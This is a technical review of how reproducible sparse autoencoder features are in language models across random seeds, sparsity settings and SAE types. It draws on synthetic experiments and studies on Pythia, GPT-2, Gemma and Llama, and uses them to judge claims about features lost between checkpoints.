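Representing a concept may take a plane or a larger subspace rather than a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a cycle, and colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

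They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual sum of directions. An SAE *captures* a manifold when a small, fixed group of features reconstructs all of it. They prove that an SAE captures a manifold in an $m$-dimensional subspace under three strict conditions. Exactly $m$ features must span that subspace, the reconstruction error must be small, and every pair of directions in the whole dictionary must have an absolute cosine below $1/(2m-1)$. For a circle, $m = 2$ and the limit is 1/3, so every pair of directions must be more than 70 degrees apart. A single pair of near-duplicate features anywhere in the dictionary violates the cosine condition.

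Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the subspace. The individual directions could be any two that span the circle's plane and satisfy the limit.

An SAE can also *tile* a manifold, with each feature active on one stretch of it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU+L1 SAEs on points on a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered an arc, and the loss fell slightly as the arcs became shorter. A circle has no natural starting point, so different seeds can put the boundaries between arcs in different places. On a curve for calendar years, one run might have a feature for 1910 to 1920, while another has one for 1915 to 1925.

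Bhalla and colleagues offer this freedom as an explanation for disagreement between seeds, since several sets of features can represent one shape equally well. Their main experiments vary the SAE type, dictionary size and sparsity but do not compare seeds, so the explanation remains an inference from geometry. It also doesn't always predict low overlap. If eight directions are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating them all by half a step, or 22.5 degrees, leaves each with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the nearest original direction. Every feature would still have a match, even though the arc it covers had moved. Tiling can produce many unmatched directions only when the features are spread thinly over the shape, as when a few of them cover a surface that extends through many dimensions.

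In practice, SAEs seem to mix capture and tiling. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and analyzed those with explained variance above 0.85. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more features than its subspace has dimensions. On the curve representing years, most SAEs had some features that recur every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. Statistics on which features are active together revealed which ones belonged to the same manifold, but cosines between decoder directions did not. Matching features one at a time by cosine can therefore miss that two groups of features represent the same manifold.

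We don't know how much of a dictionary this affects. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features used so many of them on a single common manifold that it found only 3 million concepts. But when the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling early. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real models. Even if an SAE covers a symmetric shape with only a few features, its dictionary is still not uniquely determined, as in the plane example, because rotating all of those features together doesn't change the loss.

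### Local minima and simple encoders

The uniqueness theorem applies to dictionaries that fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent may never find one. Hillar and Sommer leave open the question of under what conditions training converges.

A small example shows how the result can then depend on the seed. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, always have strength 1, occur equally often and never occur together. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and two features would have zero error if it used one feature per concept. But suppose one feature has died, meaning that it is never active, and the other points somewhere between the concepts, at an angle $\theta$ from the first. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on the first concept and $\cos^2\theta$ on the second, which add up to 1 for every $\theta$. No small change to the live feature lowers the loss, and the dead feature gets no gradient.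 One seed may therefore end with a feature for the first concept, another with a feature for the second, and a third with a blend.

The encoder adds a limit that better optimization can't remove. Suppose any two concepts can occur together, and the encoder must return the correct strength of each. Then each feature's encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with every other. This is possible only if the decoder directions are linearly independent. If some weighted sum of them were zero, its dot product with each encoder row would equal that feature's weight, so every weight would have to be zero. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 independent directions, so an SAE with 16,384 features can't meet this condition. Setting low values to zero removes false readings from inactive features, but it doesn't correct the values of active ones.

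The amortization gap is the difference between the best sparse code and the encoder's output. Because of this gap, an SAE with this kind of encoder and more features than dimensions cannot have the exact round-trip property when $k \ge 2$, however much data it is trained on. The capture theorem of Bhalla and colleagues likewise applies to an idealized method for finding codes, not to a trained encoder. An SAE's loss depends on the codes its encoder can produce, so the dictionary with the lowest loss may differ from the one that generated the data. Song and colleagues list the gap's effect on agreement between seeds as an open question.

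## Recovering known features from synthetic data

Synthetic data can show whether a feature that recurs under every seed is also correct. The experimenter chooses the concept directions and adds them together to make the data vectors, and can then compare each learned direction with the true ones as well as with those in other seeds' dictionaries.

Correct dictionaries must agree with each other. If two features each have a cosine of 0.97 with the same concept, they are at most about 28 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other is at least 0.88. But agreement doesn't imply correctness, because two features can be identical and both be wrong.

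### A dictionary of the right size

Song and colleagues drew 16 random concept directions in 8 dimensions. For each of 50,000 samples, they picked three concepts at random, gave each a random Gaussian strength, and added them up. They trained 16-feature SAEs on these samples, using five seeds. To measure recovery, they paired each dictionary's features with the true directions and averaged the cosines, as PW-MCC does for two dictionaries.

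TopK SAEs with the true $k$ of 3 scored 0.97 on recovery, while ReLU+L1 SAEs scored 0.63. Agreement between runs tracked recovery during training and ended at a similar level. Song and colleagues therefore use agreement as a proxy for recovery when the true features are unknown.

The lower score is worse than it looks, because two random dictionaries of 16 features in a space of only 8 dimensions would score about 0.6. The ReLU+L1 SAEs therefore recovered little that this measure can detect. The design may also have favoured TopK. Gaussian strengths are negative half the time, but ReLU activations can't be negative, so a ReLU+L1 SAE would need two opposite features per concept, or 32 in all. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proofs keeps negative values, and if the encoder in the experiment did too, it needed only 16. The result shows that TopK SAEs can find true concepts under conditions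 close to those of the uniqueness theorem, but it isn't good evidence that ReLU+L1 SAEs can't.

### Too many features, or too few

Song and colleagues also tried dictionaries of the wrong size. In these tests, eight concepts are active at a time, and the TopK SAEs use the correct $k$. The last row has the same setup as the one above it, except that the 800 concepts form 100 groups and each sample draws its concepts from a single group.

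| Setting | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, 16 concepts (three active) | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 160 features, 80 concepts | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 features, 800 concepts, one group | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 80 features, 800 concepts, 100 groups | 0.75 | 0.67 |

When an autoencoder has too many features, agreement between runs understates how well it recovers the known concepts. Both scores fall when it has too few, and they are closer to chance than they look, because 80 random directions in this test's 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 against 800 concepts and about 0.53 against each other.

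Grouping the concepts raised agreement between dictionaries without improving recovery, though the change is small and comes from three seeds. A training method that makes dictionaries agree more therefore does not necessarily make them more accurate.

### Rare concepts get fewer features

Language has a few very common patterns and many rare ones. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 concepts into ten groups and made the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. In an SAE with 80 features, the number of features that matched a group's concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so the most common groups got more than a proportional share. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 features and the rarest, which is a tenth as common, gets fewer than two. Recovery was also better for the common groups.

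This affects comparisons between checkpoints that use different text. If a topic becomes half as common in the text, the formula predicts about 60% fewer features for it, even though the model represents the topic exactly as before.

In a larger simulation with 400,000 concepts, features that were active more often also had closer counterparts in other runs. The relationship was weak with a dictionary of 80 features and strong with one of 10,000. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a larger dictionary has enough features for the common groups but still too few for all the rare ones.

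### The wrong number of active features

Song and colleagues varied $k$ from 2 to 16 on data where eight of 40 concepts were active at a time. Recovery peaked at $k = 8$ and fell more sharply below that value than above it, so they suggest setting $k$ to 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess at the number of active concepts.

The vectors in this test have only 8 dimensions, so any eight independent directions can reproduce any vector exactly. The spark condition therefore fails, and perfect reconstruction doesn't show which dictionary is true. The peak isn't a test of the theory, though it may still reflect something about how SAEs train.

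Song and colleagues report that agreement between runs drops when $k$ is far too small or far too large, and they recommend choosing the $k$ at which agreement peaks. They also warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too small and every run has found the same incomplete set of features.

### Twenty concepts in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to study why some features do not recur. They built 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 with ordinary directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each sample was the sum of eight concepts, all at strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs with several seeds.

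Features for the 80 ordinary concepts reappeared under nearly every seed and closely matched the true directions. Features for the other 20 concepts reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less closely. However, the subspaces these features spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance, and had fewer effective dimensions than those of the ordinary features. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recovered the shared subspace but not the individual concepts in it. They found the same pattern when they varied the subspace's dimension and the number of active concepts.

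Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the result, however. At a cutoff of 0.7, each direction matches about a quarter of the circle. If another seed's dictionary had five features at random angles in the plane, a given direction there would have a match 77% of the time. With 20 features, it would almost always have one. A figure of 0.25 therefore suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or that few of them lay in it.

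The data also contained more information about the 20 concepts than the SAEs used. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples on which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other active features. Each remainder should be close to one of the 20 true directions. When they sorted the remainders into 20 clusters, the cluster centres matched the true concepts considerably better than the SAE's features did. So at least some of the instability came from SAE training and not from a lack of information in the data. The procedure requires the number of concepts in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model.

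### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Runs can agree and all be wrong if the loss itself favours a wrong direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show this with an SAE that has one feature and data that have two perpendicular concepts. Suppose concept 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both concepts occur together on 10%, and concept 2 never occurs alone. The encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, at an angle $\theta$ from concept 1 towards concept 2. Without a sparsity penalty, the expected squared error is

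$$L(\theta) = 0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The error is 0.10 at the true direction of concept 1, where $\theta = 0$, and reaches its minimum of 0.07 at 17 degrees. Including some of concept 2 in the feature reduces the overall error, because the reduction when both concepts occur is larger than the increase when concept 1 occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. When two concepts are negatively correlated, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

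The loss has only one minimum, so every seed whose feature stays active should end up at the same wrong direction, and the reappearance probability would be 1. This prediction follows from the shape of the loss, not from comparing seeds.

Hedging can also make an unchanged concept appear to move. If concept 1 occurs alone on 10% of inputs and with concept 2 on 30%, the minimum shifts to 40 degrees away from concept 1, even though both concepts keep their directions and only how often they occur together has changed. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this, because every seed gives the same feature on a given data set. Even at 40 degrees, the feature has a cosine of 0.76 with concept 1, so a cutoff of 0.7 would count it as a correct recovery.

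A real SAE has thousands of features, but probably fewer than the model has concepts. Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in Gemma-2-2b by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and training it further. If the old features had included parts of concepts that the new ones captured, the old features should change along the new features' directions. They changed along those directions more than expected by chance at every dictionary size up to 65,536, though much less in the larger dictionaries.

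An SAE with enough features can make a similar mistake if too few of them may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built data from five perpendicular concepts, with two active on average and one correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE allowed an average of two active features learned all five concepts correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active features. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each took on part of the concept they were correlated with. This mixing did not occur when the correlation was removed. An unlucky starting point can't explain the error, since the SAE started at the correct solution.

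Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average. An SAE limited to 11 active features recovered the concepts. With a limit of 18, many features were still correct, but with a limit of 5, every feature was affected. The SAE trained with a limit of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit. Better optimization would not help, because the wrong dictionary has the lower loss. For a simple case with two concepts, they prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when the limit is too low.

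This proof shows that training ends at a wrong dictionary from any starting point, but not that all seeds end at the same one. Song and colleagues found lower agreement between runs when $k$ was too small. This may be because they chose the active concepts at random, so there were no correlations to lead the runs to the same mixture. In language, where many concepts are correlated, wrong dictionaries could agree more.

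Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of features within one dictionary as a check that doesn't rely on agreement between seeds. Mixing one concept into many features makes those features more alike, and in the simulation with 50 concepts, the average was lowest at the correct number of active features. On Gemma-2-2b, the average rose steeply below about 200 active features per token, and the SAEs were best at detecting labelled concepts at around the same number. Song and colleagues chose $k$ for the same model by agreement between seeds and found that 80 was best. The two studies used different dictionary sizes and slightly different SAEs, and neither number is known to be correct, but the most reproducible setting may well be one that mixes concepts.

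### What synthetic data leave out

All these simulations represent each concept as a single straight direction, so none includes anything like the curve for calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues fix the concepts' strengths at 1, and Song and colleagues draw them independently, but in a language model the strength of one concept may depend on which others are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use correlations that are either random or limited to one concept, while those in language follow from grammar and subject matter.

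Results about which SAE type is best may not carry over from synthetic data to language models. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU+L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, the opposite of what Song and colleagues' simulation would suggest.

None of these experiments changes a concept between two data sets. A researcher could delete one concept or rotate its direction, train SAEs with several seeds on both versions of the data, and count how often the comparison detects the real change and how often it shows a false one. That would test claims about checkpoints more directly than measuring feature recovery from a single data set.

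## Repeated training with only the random seed changed

Researchers can train the same SAE on a real language model several times from different starting weights and see which features return. The overlap they report varies widely. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported 30% overlap for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, but they cited earlier work on GPT-2 as finding more than 90%.

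### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose ran their main experiment on Pythia 160M, a small language model whose training text is public. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE.

Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which requires the encoders and decoders to agree. Pairs in the cluster of close counterparts mostly had similar meanings, while pairs in the other cluster were usually unrelated.

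EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explains the 0.7 cutoff in a blog post on the same setup. The cutoff excludes more than 99% of the features for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. However, the post reports an overlap of 53% for the same model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule. It isn't clear why this differs from the paper's figure by 11 points, but the gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between studies.

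Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine with each other. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each other SAE, only about 1% of features would have no match in any of the other eight. About 35% had none, so some features recur much more often than others. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the remaining 65% of features must recur about two times in three on average.

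The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as the researchers added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. The researchers take this to mean that some features would have no counterpart however many seeds were added, but nine dictionaries are limited evidence for where the curve ends.

### Features found in only one run

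A feature that appears in only one run may still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature from 40 examples. Using only that description, the same model then judged which of 200 passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well.

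One feature with no counterpart is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The matching paired it with a feature in the other dictionary, but their cosine similarity was 0.10. The second feature was described as active on short groups of characters inside longer words, and that description scored only 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because its scores contrast, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

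Changing the seed alone can remove a feature like this, as its absence from another dictionary trained on the same model shows. Someone comparing checkpoints could easily mistake such an absence for the loss of a real concept, because the feature has a specific meaning and a good test score.

The features that were active most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other dictionaries, and the rarest tended to have none. But many unmatched features were active more often than the typical feature that matched everywhere. EleutherAI suggested that these exceptions might be due to absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a more specific feature does. If absorption happened differently with each seed, the general features would differ between runs.

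Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical of this in the published paper. They found no evidence of absorption in these SAEs, although the available test was designed mainly for a different part of the network. They also note that absorption increases with longer training, but that longer training made their dictionaries agree more.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, so each feature can be compared against 95 other SAEs instead of eight. Each SAE had 16,384 features and $k = 64$, and was trained on the same 1 billion tokens in the same order. The activations came from layer 7 of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to.

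The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable (a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), about 10% were unstable (a match in at most 5%), and the remaining 38% or so fell between these cutoffs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe relatively few features as lying in the middle, which is true of any narrow band there but not of the whole range.

These intermediate features account for much of the disagreement between any two runs. With a mean of 0.75, about 4,100 of the 16,384 features have no match in a given new dictionary. There are at most 1,600 unstable features, and stable features can add at most about 430 to the missing ones, since each is missing no more than 5% of the time. So at least about half of the missing features are intermediate, and most of what the study reports about what unstable features are like doesn't describe them.

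By these estimates, a feature's absence is much stronger evidence that a concept was lost if the feature is stable across seeds. Suppose again that a researcher gives the loss of a concept a 10% chance before looking at the second checkpoint. If the missing feature is a random one from this dictionary, its absence raises the chance to about 31%. If the feature is stable, the chance rises to at least 69%, and if it is unstable, the chance stays below 11%.

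### Rare features and fragments of words

Unstable features in the GPT-2 dictionaries are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features of one SAE. The descriptions of unstable features were often about spelling, such as words starting with "Div" or "Tro". Those of stable features were more often about how words are used, such as reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", and words that express uncertainty.

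Among descriptions that had scored above 0.7 in testing, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. In a test with 50 features from each group, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

Many features about spelling are still stable, so they shouldn't all be dismissed. About 740 stable features have "substring" in their description, compared with about 400 unstable ones, because stable features are much more common overall. Punctuation also often triggers unstable features, so there is some reason to suspect that a percent-sign feature is unstable. Confirming this requires counting how often the feature reappears when training is repeated with different seeds.

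Unstable features also have less effect on the model's predictions when researchers remove them, even after allowing for how rarely they are active.

### Different features in a similar subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that a shared region underlies the unstable features, and their argument starts from the number of dimensions those features fill.

They measure this with effective rank. Put a set of decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix, and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be its singular values, which give the matrix's strength along its successive main directions. With $q_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

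$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big)$$

If the singular values are equal along $r$ perpendicular directions and zero elsewhere, the effective rank is $r$. If some of those $r$ values are much smaller than the others, the effective rank is lower. Larger sets of directions tend to fill more of the activations' 768 dimensions, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of equal size from each group.

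| Features | Effective rank / 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reappearance at most 0.01 | 0.587 | about 450 |
| Reappearance at most 0.05 | 0.649 | about 500 |
| Reappearance at least 0.95 | 0.808 | about 620 |
| Reappearance at least 0.99 | 0.804 | about 620 |

The unstable features therefore fill 20 to 27% fewer dimensions than the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the same dimensions return. They took the $r$ leading dimensions of the unstable features from seed $a$ and projected the unstable features from seed $s$ onto them. If $P_a$ is that projection and $X_s$ is the matrix of unstable features from seed $s$, the share of squared length that survives is

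$$\frac{\lVert P_a X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

Averaged over pairs of seeds, this share was close to the share that seed $s$'s own leading dimensions retain. By this measure, the subspace recurs across seeds even though the individual features don't.

This result is weaker than it appears because the subspace is so large. In a 768-dimensional space, a random 500-dimensional subspace would retain 65% of the squared length of a typical direction. Every SAE trained on the same activations also has to cover the directions along which those activations vary most, so there would be some agreement even without any shared concepts.

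A second test gives better evidence that the region is specific to unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one seed's dictionary to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to other seeds' dictionaries, where it worked almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of its picks that are right, was about 0.73 for features that never recurred and 0.67 for those that recurred at most 10% of the time. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2 or less. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a recognizable part of activation space that is roughly the same for every seed.

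It is unclear what that part contains. It may hold a fixed set of concepts that each SAE divides up differently, as in the simulation with 20 concepts in one plane. Or each SAE may place features there more or less arbitrarily to reduce whatever error the stable features leave. Either would produce features that don't recur. If two SAEs each placed 1,600 directions at random in a 500-dimensional subspace, a typical direction's nearest match would have a cosine below 0.2, far short of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues favour shared structure over noise, but caution that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

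Comparing subspaces between checkpoints would avoid some false reports of lost features. But it would probably miss the loss of a single concept, such as the percent sign, because removing one of the subspace's about 500 directions would barely change the measure.

### A model with random weights

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. The fraction of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable.

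Many automatic descriptions still scored well, which matches an earlier finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that Gerasimov and colleagues cite. Even a random network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find features that are active on particular words, as in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues. A good description shows that a feature follows a pattern in the text, but not that the model learned that pattern.

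High stability is therefore some evidence of learning. A trained model could still represent a concept that SAEs divide up differently each time, so low stability isn't evidence against learning. The control used the main experiment's TopK settings. ReLU+L1 SAEs are far more stable than TopK SAEs on the trained GPT-2, and they might also be more stable on the random one, which would make their stability weaker evidence of learning.

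### The more favourable reports

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC (average one-to-one cosine) of about 0.80 for language models, based on a comparison of SAE types. They trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, using 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds for each type. They also trained the same types on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
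|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU+L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

(A Gated SAE uses separate computations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. The table leaves out two other variants, which scored between 0.57 and 0.63.)

For each SAE type, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings (six for most types) and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The table therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve, and an SAE tuned for reconstruction may well score lower. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, so the runs may agree partly because they all found the same incomplete set of features.

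Although the average cosine is 0.82, some features have no real counterpart in the other run. Song and colleagues matched features between two Pythia runs and found that 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could pass a cutoff of 0.7. Since the average over all pairs is 0.82, those 83% must average about 0.9, so most of them probably do pass. That puts the overlap in the same range as the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found using dictionaries of the same size on a similar model.

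Song and colleagues also checked whether feature pairs with higher cosines have more similar meanings. For a sample of pairs, one language model described both features, and another rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Matched features in this experiment therefore tend to have the same meaning, at least by a language model's judgement.

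Rare features agreed less, as they did on GPT-2. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the 33 most frequent ones had 0.96. Most features were active between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, and their average was 0.84. The standard deviation in that group was 0.21, so frequency alone does not reliably predict whether a particular feature will reappear.

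The figures above 90% are older and harder to trace. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to two studies of GPT-2 with ReLU+L1 SAEs:

- Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, plotted each feature's highest cosine with the features from a second seed and concluded that ordinary SAEs learn similar features under both.
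- Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, mainly to study how the features change as the dictionary grows.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that features in the earlier dictionaries recurred more often because those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation for Braun and colleagues' SAEs, which started with 46,080 features. About 26,000 of these were still in use after training, close to the 32,768 in the Pythia experiment.

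Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's final output without requiring them to reconstruct the activations at their own layer. These SAEs learned quite different features under different seeds. When the loss also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the features became similar across seeds again. Features seem to depend more on the seed when the loss constrains the activations less.

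### Why the figures range from 30% to over 90%

The studies differ in several ways at once, as their main results show:

| Study | Model | SAE and features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 | encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 | same | 42% |
| EleutherAI | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 | same | 53% |
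| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 | nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | TopK, 16,384 | average cosine, best setting | 0.82 |

The measures become more lenient from top to bottom, which would spread out the results even if the dictionaries were equally reproducible. But leniency can't account for all of the spread. In a Pythia SAE with 131,000 features, EleutherAI dropped the cosine cutoffs and required only that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, and more than 30% of the features still failed this test.

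The dictionaries also get smaller from top to bottom. Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia, larger dictionaries overlap less when everything else stays the same, so dictionary size probably explains part of the gap between 30% and 75%.

The type of SAE has a large effect, but not all studies agree on its direction. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU+L1 and Gated SAEs than with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU+L1 more stable than TopK at similar sparsity. With about 62 features active per token, 81% of the ReLU+L1 SAE's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. A dictionary like that could plausibly have an average overlap above 90%, so the older figures may well be right. However, the ReLU+L1 SAE reconstructed the activations less well, with an explained variance of 0.83 compared with 0.89 for TopK. JumpReLU was between the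 two in stability, with 62% of features stable and 3% unstable, and its explained variance was almost the same as TopK's.

Song and colleagues, however, ranked ReLU+L1 last. Features that are rarely or never active may explain much of this. Their ReLU+L1 SAEs had many more of these features than their TopK SAEs, and training doesn't change a feature that is never active, so it stays close to a random direction. If half of a dictionary consisted of such features, with an average cosine of 0.15, and the other half averaged 0.80, the PW-MCC would be about 0.47, the score they report. That split is invented, but it shows that unused features alone could produce a score this low. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains inactive features, which may be why they didn't see the same effect.

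Song and colleagues present TopK as a way to achieve consistency. They describe the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found as a result for standard SAEs, but it came from a TopK SAE. Choosing TopK therefore doesn't guarantee that features will recur when the seed changes.

The model and the layer matter as well. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on three layers of each of three models. Each cell gives the unstable fraction followed by the stable fraction:

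| Model (layers) | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (4, 7, 10) | 21.9% / 33.9% | 8.0% / 44.7% | 3.1% / 48.4% |
| Pythia 160M (4, 7, 10) | 13.6% / 42.1% | 6.2% / 51.3% | 6.4% / 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B (7, 12, 18) | 4.2% / 65.3% | 1.3% / 56.3% | 0.5% / 68.1% |

The fractions for GPT-2's middle layer differ from the main experiment's 10% and 52%, even though the layer and dictionary size are the same, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between layers 4 and 10 is much larger. A researcher who measured reappearance in a late layer and applied the result to an early one would be far too confident about missing features.

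Gemma 2 2B is more than ten times the size of the other two models and has the fewest unstable features, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the low overlap in Llama 3 8B. The larger dictionary and the stricter matching rule are more likely causes, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time on Llama.

Outside language models, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an even lower figure. In networks that learn to solve differential equations, with three SAE seeds per network, matched features had an average cosine of only about 0.35. The paper's interpretation is that the seeds produce different but equally valid decompositions of the same activations. Whether 0.35 indicates any agreement depends on the size of the layer. In a layer of 64 units, for example, two unrelated dictionaries of 256 features would have an average cosine of about a third when each feature is matched to its nearest counterpart.

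## Changing the sparsity, the dictionary size and the training data

The published figures for agreement between seeds come from SAEs that differ in several settings at once, but a few experiments change only one setting at a time. These experiments matter for comparisons between checkpoints because a setting affects how often a feature reappears when only the seed changes. If the two SAEs being compared also differ in a setting, that difference alone can add or remove features.

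### The type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The cutoffs for stable and unstable features are again 95% and 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU+L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU+L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
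| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.)

ReLU+L1 may be more stable than TopK partly because it leaves out the parts of the activations that are hard to reconstruct, but that can't be the whole reason. In a rough comparison from the table, ReLU+L1 with 91 active features and TopK with 32 have nearly the same explained variance, and TopK still has about nine times as many unstable features.

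Greater stability also doesn't have to make reconstruction much worse. A JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 active features explains as much variance as a TopK autoencoder with 80, and has a third as many unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a penalty stabilizes training by reducing the number of nearly equivalent solutions. For example, suppose a concept occurs alone at strength 1. A dictionary that contains its direction reconstructs it exactly with one activation of 1. A dictionary that instead has two perpendicular features, one 45 degrees to each side of the concept, reconstructs it exactly with two activations of 0.71. A TopK SAE with $k$ of at least 2 therefore has the same loss on this input with either dictionary. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, which is 1 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second, so it pushes every seed towards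 the first. HierarchicalTopK also favours the first, because it is trained to reconstruct inputs with fewer active features as well, and with only one the second dictionary has a squared error of 0.5.

Two other explanations fit the table less well. JumpReLU has an abrupt cutoff at each feature's threshold, yet it is much more stable than TopK, which counts against Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that TopK's abrupt cutoff makes its loss harder to optimize. Giving every token the same number of features doesn't seem to be the problem either, since BatchTopK drops that rule and gives almost identical results to TopK.

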